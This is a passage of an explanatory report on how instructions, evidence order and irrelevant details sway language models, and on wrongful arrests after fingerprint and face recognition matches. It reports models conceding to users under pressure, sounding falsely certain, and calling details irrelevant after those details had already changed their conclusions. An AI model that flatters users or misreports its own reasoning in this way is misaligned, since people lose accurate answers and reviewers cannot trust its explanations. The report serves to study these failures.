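The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only the differences within each column matter. A deployer who tested these instructions on ordinary questions would find nothing wrong with them. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a similar warning about calibration. A model's expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose by only 0.006 after it was trained to be sycophantic, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

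The 82% is a weaker argument for telling models to resist pressure than it looks. The simulated user was arguing against the model's answers, so a model that never changed its answers would also have scored well. Basta and colleagues tested such instructions with users who were sometimes right. They told models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to check an answer again, and to change it only if the check or a specific argument supported the change.

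With this instruction, GPT-6 Luna gave up 0.7% of its right answers to users who claimed expertise, down from 6.7%, but it corrected only 32% of its wrong answers, down from 61%. Its criterion rose, while d′ hardly changed. The instruction clearly improved discrimination only in Llama, which had conceded to nearly everyone without it, and barely affected the smallest Ministral model's tendency to concede. A deployer can therefore use a prompt to choose which mistakes a model makes more often, but may need to let the model look up sources or check calculations to reduce both kinds.

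### Instructions about confidence itself

A deployer can also tell a model how sure to sound. An instruction that forbids hedging, such as "never say that you are unsure", may be the simplest way for a deployer to create false certainty, but none of the experiments described here directly tested one.

Some indirect evidence shows that the confidence a model states depends on its instructions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models' confidence ratings were less stable when the request for the rating was reworded (0.913 on a stability measure) than when the request for the answer was reworded (0.986). Changes to the rating request included asking for "certainty" instead of "probability" and using a different scale. *DirEAG* (2026) describes a method called SteerConf, which uses prompts to steer a model's confidence and collects several ratings for the same question. *Self-Anchoring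 Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* cites work by Xiong and colleagues for the claim that models get worse at judging their own knowledge when told to be decisive.

An instruction against hedging could do harm even if it never changed an answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It sounds sure about 60 and gets 57 of those right. It hedges on the other 40 and gets 22 right. A reader who relies only on the confident answers will be right 95% of the time. If the deployer forbids hedging, the model still gets 79 right, but all 100 answers now sound equally sure. The reader can no longer tell which 40 answers the model would have hedged, and those contain 18 of the 21 errors.

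Many accuracy tests would miss this loss because they count only right and wrong answers. The instruction might also change the answers themselves, for example by making a model guess when it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

### Why deployers might choose agreeable models

Users may prefer a model that puts agreement first to one that puts accuracy first. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.7 for respect on average, compared with 4.5 for the agreement-first version. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any other, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions (3.7 compared with 4.3).

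A deployer who chose a system prompt by user ratings would therefore reject the version that best withstood pressure. But the deployer would have little reason to make the model more sycophantic, because neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the one without special instructions.

The policy questions had no correct answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions changed the model's tone and its willingness to disagree at the same time, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a deployer might be able to improve the model's tone without losing accuracy.

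People also became less sure of their own opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the version without special instructions, although the evidence for an overall difference among the four versions was borderline. Some of those people may have had good reason to become less sure, but a customer might not rate the experience highly.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions, so a deployer looking at the finished work would see no obvious benefit from the less popular version. But the emails were short and fairly easy, and better feedback might matter more in a harder task.

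*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which hedged language lowered people's trust, while confident language raised it even when the answer was wrong. A company competing for customers may see every "I'm not sure" as bad for business, particularly if customers rarely discover which confident answers were mistaken. Short answers also appeal to companies because they are quicker to read and cheaper to produce.

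### What OpenAI lets deployers ask for

Companies that develop models can limit what deployers may ask of them, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Developers, who are often the deployers, can direct how their applications behave within boundaries OpenAI sets.

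The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, so a deployer presumably has wide freedom to ask for short or friendly answers. An instruction to hide uncertainty would conflict with the honesty value, and which should prevail depends on how much authority the relevant rule has. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that a small number of hard rules bind everyone, while developers or users can override a larger set of defaults.

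In an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2025, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" had more authority, but still ranked below a developer's instructions. If these ranks still apply, a deployer could override all three. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but he is judging the whole document, and the rank of any one rule may have changed.

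The Model Spec also describes intended behavior, which can differ from what a model does. When Naveed and Fain used a system prompt to tell an OpenAI model to put agreement above accuracy, its accuracy under pressure fell from 60% to 9%.

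## How irrelevant details and evidence order sway language models

Some fingerprint examiners changed their conclusions after hearing about a confession, even though nobody had argued with them. Language models can similarly change their answers when no user disagrees with them, because of the order of the evidence, a request for an early rating or an irrelevant detail. The size of this effect varies greatly between models and tasks.

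### The order of the evidence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case began with the charges, followed by one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The model then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

The researchers randomly varied which part came first and whether the model also had to give a rating after reading only that part. They ran 720 separate trials per model for each set of instructions. They compared the results with an earlier experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys, gave 715 final ratings of the same cases.

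The table shows the average final ratings.

| Who rated | Early rating? | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but still statistically significant. The ratings were almost the same when the researchers reduced the random variation in the models' answers, so that variation alone does not explain the effect.

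Someone who weighs evidence only by its content should reach the same conclusion regardless of the order in which it is presented. Suppose the odds of guilt start even, the incriminating evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, and the exonerating evidence has a ratio of 1/3. The odds end at 2 to 1 in favor of guilt whichever comes first, because 6 × 1/3 = 1/3 × 6 = 2.

In ordinary writing, however, later statements often correct earlier ones or draw a conclusion from them. Bessis and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this pattern from text. Giving more weight to the last paragraph may make sense for a news story, but it is a poor rule for a case file, where the order may depend only on who wrote the file or which side spoke first.

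Order can also matter in medical diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models the same evidence about a patient in different orders. Reordering changed 29% to 53% of final outcomes, depending on the model. That range overstates the effect of order alone, because a model could settle on a diagnosis before seeing all the evidence. When the model had seen the same evidence in both runs, 6% to 21% of outcomes differed, excluding one model that usually stopped early.

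### Asking for an early rating

Asking GPT-4o for an early rating added no evidence, but it raised the final ratings by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part came last. An operator could therefore raise GPT-4o's average rating from 3.54 to 6.04, without changing any facts, by putting the incriminating part last and asking for an early rating.

GPT-5.2's final ratings rose by 0.33 points when the incriminating part came last and hardly changed when the exonerating part did. In people, an early rating seemed to strengthen the effect of whichever part came last. Their final ratings rose by 0.39 points when the incriminating part came last and fell by 0.54 when the exonerating part did.

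The cause is unclear. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier rating, much as Gemma stuck more closely to an answer it could see. That could explain why GPT-4o's final ratings rose when it had first rated the incriminating part. But they rose most when it had first rated the exonerating part alone. That first rating was presumably low, so anchoring on it should have lowered the final one.

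Earlier judgments can pull later ones toward them or push them away. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites one study in which models' scores shifted toward an earlier score for the same item, and another in which models rated documents as less relevant after judging highly relevant ones. GPT-4o's rise after exonerating evidence looks more like the second result, a contrast effect, although that study compared different documents.

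The interruption may also matter, because the early rating separated the two parts of the case. Bessis and colleagues propose testing this by asking a neutral question between the parts. If guilt ratings still rose, the cause would be the extra step rather than the act of judging guilt.

The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, so it can't show whether an early rating makes the final one better or worse. It does show that asking for an early rating affects the final one. A company that has a model screen cases and then review them in full could get different results from one that asks only for a final review, even with the same model and files.

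### Instructions that were meant to help

Bessis and colleagues also tested whether three sets of instructions would reduce these effects. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, one told it to take its time and reason carefully, and one also told it to be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but the same instruction made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2's. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled its order effect, adding 0.39 points. The legal expert and justification instructions also increased the effect of an early rating on GPT-5.2, and none of the three instructions reliably reduced that effect in either model.

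The models had to reply with only a number, and the researchers didn't ask them to write out their reasoning because that would have added another intermediate step. Other instructions might work better, and both models are now old. But an operator can't assume that a sensible-sounding instruction helps, because one that slightly helped GPT-4o had no effect on GPT-5.2.

Giving a model a role can also bias it. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026) reports that models assigned a political identity were up to 90% more likely to evaluate scientific evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Instructions meant to remove the bias were largely ineffective. The effect resembles the partisan bias of forensic experts who believe they are working for one side. Telling a model to act as a prosecutor's assistant might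 therefore also influence how it reads the evidence, though the experiment did not test that role.

### Details that models call irrelevant

Reviewers may not be able to catch contextual bias by reading a model's explanation. For *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) wrote neutral murder mysteries, then added details about people's gender, race or relationships and checked whether the models' reasoning changed. Every model showed some bias. Models also described a detail as irrelevant to the judgment when it had already influenced their conclusions.

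Relationships, especially hostile ones, had a significantly larger effect than race or gender. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers have focused on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships. Another possible reason is that hostility can be evidence of a motive, so a detective might reasonably give it some weight in a murder case. But if a model's output describes the hostility as irrelevant and its conclusion still changes, either the description is wrong or the conclusion shouldn't have changed.

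The largest model was the most stable, but several smaller models were more stable than much larger ones, so an operator can't judge this risk by size alone. Even when models reached the right conclusion, the added details often affected their reasoning. A test that checks only final answers would miss this, and the same reasoning might lead to a wrong answer in a closer case.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that compare two texts. The researchers labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30% in favor of the newer label. The shift was 16% on a second set of texts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was less affected on both sets. The paper calls this bias unacknowledged. The dates were arbitrary, although a real recent date might be a sensible clue to the quality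 of a factual answer.

After an argument with a user, most models will usually produce an explanation that mentions the user's influence. A detail in a case file is easier to overlook, and the model's explanation may omit it or even dismiss it. Running the same case several times with the detail and several times without it, then comparing the conclusions, is more reliable than relying on the explanation. The repeated runs are necessary because a model may give different answers to identical questions.

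### Text that overrides an image

Many forensic examiners compare images, so it matters whether text can change how a model interprets a picture. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks such as finding defects in manufactured products and judging whether a robot had finished its job. They tested eight "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a probability without writing out their reasoning, and five general-purpose models, which were the basis for most of the decision models.

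In some trials, the researchers added a false statement about something visible in the image. The statement led decision models to give wrong answers in 19% of the cases they had gotten right without it, compared with 33% for general-purpose models. Decision models adopted the suggested wrong answer in 43% of defect inspections but only 8% of document classifications.

To check whether the decision models could tell that the statements were false, Li and colleagues took 456 of the tasks and asked the models about each false statement separately, as a yes-or-no question about the image. The models rejected 86% of the statements.

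| Did the model reject the false statement when asked separately? | Errors in the task | Errors when told to look at the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22% | 15% |
| No | 55% | 52% |

Telling the models to look at the image first therefore helped mainly when they could already recognize that the statement was false. This suggests that they often had the information needed to reject the statement but did not use it.

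This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 86% figure covers only false statements, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also score well. And some of the errors in the table may be ordinary mistakes, since the decision models got about a quarter of the original tasks wrong without added text.

Text can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. When the researchers added a wrong conclusion from a user, a tool or an earlier system, the probability of the suggested answer rose by an average of 7 percentage points in decision models and 14 in general-purpose models, even when the chosen answer stayed the same. An operator who checks only whether answers change would miss this shift in confidence.

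In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) found a larger effect with 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense. GPT-5.1 answered 26% of questions correctly from the image alone, but only 8% when it also saw a false description. It scored 84% when it described the image before seeing the text, then compared its description with the text. When it could see the text in both steps, it scored 64%, so hiding the text at first accounts for 20 points of the improvement.

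These results depend heavily on the model and the text. When GPT-4o wrote new false descriptions for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with the image and text together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9% from the images alone but 52% with the original false descriptions, perhaps because the text helped it understand what the question was about. Hiding the text during the first step slightly lowered Kimi-K2.5's score.

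### When models ignore irrelevant text

Some models seem to ignore irrelevant text. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, which decide whether a request to a chatbot is safe. Some requests contained new slang or referred to recent events, and notes explaining the slang or events improved the judges' performance by about 10% on average. When the researchers shuffled the notes, so that each request came with an explanation of something else, performance did not noticeably fall.

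But a note about an unrelated slang word gives a judge no reason to prefer either verdict, whereas a confession suggests a particular one. The result shows that these judges could ignore unrelated details, which is easier than ignoring a misleading clue.

A model's overall accuracy can also stay stable while many of its individual answers change. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, reordering the options changed 24% of one general-purpose model's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Irrelevant records from other tasks changed 9% of the decision models' answers and 15% of the general-purpose models'. But merely relabelling the options changed 14% of the general-purpose models' answers, so many of these changes may reflect general instability rather than contextual bias.

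The safety judges may also have ignored irrelevant notes because they seldom changed their verdicts, even when they should have. Alloula and colleagues gave them new definitions of "unsafe" that required them to change more than 15% of their verdicts on one set of requests, but the judges changed only about 5%. The judges that changed their verdicts most often in response to relevant notes also tended to change them more often in response to irrelevant ones.

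Li and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. They told models that a tool had reached a particular conclusion, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The table compares a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a decision model, d1-3B. Corrected answers again count as hits, and abandoned right answers count as false alarms.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected when the tool was right | Right answers abandoned when the tool was wrong | d′ | c |
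|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92% | 77% | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| d1-3B | 28% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The decision model resisted bad advice much better, but it was about equally poor at telling bad advice from good. It resisted because it required more evidence before changing its answer, so an operator who chose it for its resistance would also lose most of the benefit of a reliable tool.

Models also seem easier to sway when they know less about the subject. Alloula and colleagues found about twice as many changed verdicts on requests with new slang or recent events as on a set with more familiar content. This resembles the finding that case information affects forensic experts most when the evidence is ambiguous. A model may therefore seem immune to irrelevant details when tested on easy questions, yet be swayed by them in a case where it has little else to go on.

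### What tests of forensic images cover

Researchers have begun to test whether general-purpose models can compare fingerprints. *SLAPBench* (Pyakurel and Murshed, 2026) gave five models 7,832 pairs of images, each image showing four fingers of one hand pressed on a scanner. Of these pairs, 7,656 came from different people. Claude Opus 4.8 did best when asked simply whether the prints came from the same person, but it answered "same person" for 20% of the pairs from different people.

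The researchers then added a sentence explaining that one person's prints vary slightly between scans while the ridge patterns stay the same. Claude's false match rate rose to 51%, and the other four models' rates rose to 99–100%. With the simpler question, Claude had accepted nearly all the true matches, so a "same person" answer had a likelihood ratio of about 5. With the added sentence, the ratio could be at most 2, even if Claude accepted every true match.

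The sentence seems to have encouraged the models to excuse differences between prints and so require less evidence for a match. Because it was accurate and relevant, this isn't contextual bias in the forensic sense. An operator could cause the same problem while trying to be helpful.

Asking models for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no showed that some could tell matches from non-matches fairly well, but Claude's numbers were too high. The instructions defined 65 as 65% confidence that the prints came from the same person. Claude averaged 91 for true matches and 48 for prints from different people. If half the pairs matched, its average confidence in a match would be about 70%.

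These tests are a limited guide to forensic work. Each true match paired two versions of the same scan at different resolutions, which should be much easier to match than two separate impressions of a finger. All the prints were scans of whole fingertips, unlike the partial or smudged prints that examiners often get from crime scenes.

Tests of face comparison have focused on other questions. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a test of nine models for gender and ethnic bias. Each model received two face images and a standard question about whether both showed the same person.

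Neither test included case information, such as a confession, an alibi or a criminal record. The results with product defects and unusual pictures make it plausible that such details would influence a model's comparison of fingerprints or faces, but they don't show by how much. Researchers could measure this by adapting Dror and Charlton's experiment with fingerprint experts. They would give a model the same pairs of prints many times, with a confession, an alibi or no case information, and check whether its answers and confidence moved in the direction each detail suggests.

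## Documented misidentifications, from fingerprint search to face recognition

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually changed one influence at a time. In a real investigation, a search result may pass from an analyst to a detective, a prosecutor and a judge, and several influences can affect how they interpret it. An official inquiry established how this happened in a fingerprint case from 2004. Accounts of the later face recognition cases come mostly from lawsuits, police statements and news reports, so many of their claims are unproven.

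### Brandon Mayfield

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from the bag. The FBI wrongly matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006), examined the causes of the error.

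According to the review's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, an FBI examiner named Terry Green marked features of the print, and a computer searched databases covering more than 47 million people for similar prints. The search of criminal records returned 20 candidates. Mayfield, whose prints were on file because of an arrest as a teenager, ranked fourth. Green decided that Mayfield's print matched and, following the unit's usual practice, stopped comparing the crime scene print with the other candidates. The FBI later had to get the real culprit's prints from Spain, which suggests that they were not in its own files and that all 20 candidates were therefore wrong.

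Green told investigators that at this point he knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from, so nothing about Mayfield's life could have influenced the first identification. The inspector general also rejected the claim that examiners had trusted the computer too much, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. The computer contributed mainly by finding an innocent person with an unusually similar print. In a passage quoted by Forensic Resources, the inspector general warns that searching such an enormous database raises the danger of a "close non-match".

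One of the main causes was bias from Mayfield's known prints, which the inspector general calls circular reasoning. After comparing the print with Mayfield's, the FBI revised its reading of points that Green had marked for the computer search. Some of the features it used to identify Mayfield do not exist in the culprit's prints. This resembles the experiment in which seeing a candidate's print changed how examiners judged the print from the crime scene.

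Some evidence contradicted the identification from the start. The upper left part of the crime scene print did not match Mayfield's finger, and Green attributed the mismatch to a separate touch. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, told the inspector general that this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation.

FBI policy required a second examiner to verify the identification. Wieners, who had already told Green that the comparison looked good, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience. Massey would have known from the request that a colleague had already made an identification, and he confirmed it. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed dissimilarities, but neither had time to study them properly. One may have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing. Another unit chief also reviewed the report, but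 checked only its format and paperwork.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance on March 19. Agents then learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found no evidence that he had travelled to Spain, and his passport had expired. Green had already established that the second usable fingerprint on the bag was not Mayfield's.

In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Spanish examiners use that word for any comparison that does not produce an identification, so the FBI had some reason to wonder whether the examiners had excluded Mayfield or were unsure. Green and Wieners looked at the prints again and kept their conclusion. An FBI supervisor who had spoken to the laboratory summed up its position in an email as "No doubt about it!!!!"

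To explain the lack of other evidence, investigators also began to favor the theory that Mayfield had touched the bag in the United States before someone else took it to Spain. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". The fruitless searches should have made the FBI less sure of the fingerprint, but its investigators adjusted their account of the crime to fit the fingerprint instead.

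The FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness on May 6, after a reporter had asked about an American suspect. On May 19 the Spanish police identified Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, as the source of the print. Mayfield left detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologized. It later identified the second print as Daoud's too.

### Bias cascade and bias snowball

Dror distinguishes two ways bias can spread through an investigation. In a bias cascade, irrelevant information passes from one stage to the next, as when a verifier learns the first examiner's answer. In a bias snowball, the bias also grows as it spreads, because the people it affects produce new information that influences others.

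The Mayfield case seems to include both. Green's conclusion passed to Massey, which is a cascade. It also led agents to investigate Mayfield's life, and what they found may have made the laboratory less willing to doubt the print. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, one examiner admitted that the laboratory might have caught the error if the print had matched someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a character in washing machine advertisements.

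Investigators have trouble detecting a bias snowball because each new fact looks like separate support. Agents knew about Mayfield's religion and his former client only because the fingerprint had led them to him. If they investigated thousands of innocent people as closely, they would find something suspicious-looking about many of them.

### Robert Williams

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of designer watches from a store two years earlier. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), face recognition software had returned Williams's driver's license photograph as a likely match to a man in the store. During questioning, police told him the arrest was based solely on a face recognition line-up.

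Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. According to the ACLU, which represented him, the settlement bars police from arresting someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up held directly after one. It also requires them to have independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they put someone the software returned in a line-up.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. Face recognition software returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge seems to have relied on that result and on basic comparisons with her social media accounts and driver's license photograph.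 Prosecutors charged her with eight felonies, and US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025.

Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota. Her lawyer later produced bank records, including one of a cigarette purchase, that put her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She left jail on December 24, when prosecutors had dropped the charges or were about to.

News reports differ on how long she was in custody. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, gives six months, WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives "nearly six months", and Biometric Update gives four, five and six months in the same article. She was arrested in July and released on December 24, so she was held for 146 to 176 days, or roughly five to six months. TechSpot reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before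 officers took her to North Dakota, and the four-month figure probably covers only that period. That leaves at most 68 days in Fargo's Cass County Jail, the only jail Coen (2026) mentions in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*.

Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026. She alleges that Heck pursued the charges despite knowing that she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the physical description of the woman in the bank's footage. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the search results were meant only as leads, or that the probe image was the photograph on the fake identity card rather than a frame from the footage.

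If that is right, the search result could show only that Lipps resembled the person on the card. To connect her with the crime, police also had to establish that the woman in the bank was the person on the card, since forgers can use anyone's photograph. According to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo did not think the results alone could support charges.

Police Chief David Zibolski at first defended the investigation. He pointed out that prosecutors had found enough evidence to file charges, and added that "the system isn't perfect". In March 2026 he admitted that his department had made errors and apologized to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Ratanpal reports that Lipps's lawyers asked for a statement that she had no part in the crime but did not get one. The dismissal of the charges leaves prosecutors free to charge her again. On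 December 2, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city had asked a federal judge to throw out her lawsuit.

### Robert Dillon

The "93% match" in the Florida case identified Robert Dillon as the man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). CBS dates the arrest to 2023, but that was the year of the search. Waagmeester (2026), in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*, and the ACLU's complaint both put the arrest eight months after the match. The police therefore had no obvious need to hurry and could have used some of that time to check where Dillon had been.

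Dillon argued with the arresting officer for 20 minutes. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026), he recalls that the officer kept insisting the picture was Dillon's mugshot. That may well have been true, since the software had found a real photograph of Dillon, but it didn't establish that Dillon was the man in the restaurant.

Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, and Dillon needed almost a year to get the arrest removed from his record. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office told ABC News that they could not comment. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the face recognition system, denied that it had failed to train officers. It said that results are "never 'matches'", and that only an officer who made an arrest solely because of a search result is liable for doing so.

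The sheriff's office that oversees the system thus rejects the word other officers used to describe its result to a judge. The ACLU replies that the agencies should have had safeguards to stop those officers. Both could be right, since an agency can teach people a rule without checking whether they follow it.

### Alvi Choudhury

Around the start of 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had searched the Police National Database with footage of the burglar, and that the facial recognition software had returned Choudhury's picture.

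Choudhury says the burglar looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence that he was in meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He also says the officers who came to interview him already knew from the footage that he was not the suspect.

Thames Valley Police apologized for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage, after the software had returned him. But the force told Choudhury that bias in the software might have led to the arrest. Home Office research had found that, at some settings, the software wrongly returned someone in 4.0% of searches for Asian faces and 0.04% of searches for white faces, so a match at those settings is much weaker evidence against an Asian person than against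 a white person.

The officers' assessment was not independent of the software, which had selected Choudhury's face for its resemblance to the burglar's. The experiments on labels suggest that knowing about the match would also have made the officers more likely to judge that the faces matched.

Police had Choudhury's picture only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. When they mistakenly arrested him again, they took another picture, which the software can also find in later searches. Mayfield was also in the FBI's criminal file because of an earlier charge, which had been dismissed. An arrest that doesn't lead to a conviction can still expose a person to every later search of the database.

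### How a lookalike contaminates a line-up

A photo line-up tests whether a witness recognizes the suspect among several similar-looking people, known as fillers. Police usually suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a stolen card found in the person's home. If that suspect is innocent, there is no particular reason for them to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness with a good memory will probably reject everyone, and one who guesses is more likely to pick a filler than the suspect.

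A line-up is a much weaker test if software chose the suspect. An innocent person at the top of a candidate list may be one of the culprit's closest lookalikes among millions of people. The fillers, whom police usually choose from a much smaller set of pictures, will probably resemble the culprit less. The witness may then pick the innocent suspect because their memory of the culprit is accurate. Showing the pictures one at a time, or having an officer who doesn't know the suspect run the line-up, would not solve this problem.

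The problem is worse if the witness has seen the culprit only in surveillance footage. The witness then compares the suspect with the same images the software used for its search, so the line-up adds another opinion about those images but no memory of the event.

Detroit's settlement addresses the problem by requiring other evidence before a line-up. Police could also choose fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does, perhaps from the same candidate list. But some of those people could be suspects themselves, and the list would be a poor source of fillers if it included the culprit.

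### Counting one resemblance twice

Suppose that a crime has one culprit and that 10,000 other people could have committed it. The prior odds against any one person are then 10,000 to 1. A search returns someone, and this result is 1,000 times more probable if the person is the culprit than if not. The odds become:

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10

About ten of the 10,000 innocent people would match as well as the culprit does, so the person returned has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being the culprit.

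A witness then picks this person from a line-up. Suppose that such witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time but pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pick is 60/3 = 20. An investigator who treats the pick as independent of the search will calculate:

1/10 × 20 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%, so the person now looks more likely guilty than not. But the 3% figure applies to suspects who don't especially resemble the culprit. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 60/40 = 1.5.

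| Evidence | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| After the match | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| After the line-up, wrongly treated as independent | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| After the line-up, allowing for the resemblance | 3 to 20 | 13% |

The 60%, 3% and 40% are assumptions, and the real rates would depend on the witness and the quality of the line-up. The error can also grow with each further comparison. If a detective agrees that the two faces match and counts this as another independent finding with a ratio of 5, the mistaken odds rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, even though every step after the search has drawn on the same resemblance.

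Evidence about where the person was at the time is different, because it does not depend on the person's face. Suppose bank records show a purchase in another state, and such records are 100 times more probable if the person is innocent. They would reduce even the mistaken 67% to about 2%. If police made one such check before the arrest, it could undo most of the harm from double counting.

### The Kentucky ruling

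In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether police may arrest someone because of a face recognition match alone. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, over an arrest for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check.

According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. At this stage, the judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

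Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish what Kilmer did. One district judge's decision also does not bind other courts. But it suggests that an officer who relies on a match alone may face personal liability.

Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Lipps makes a similar complaint about what Heck left out. In an Ohio case, the NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, argued that a court was right to exclude evidence because a detective had made false statements in a warrant application. Judges are supposed to be an independent check on the police, but they can't question a match without knowing where it came from.

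### Why lead-only policies fail

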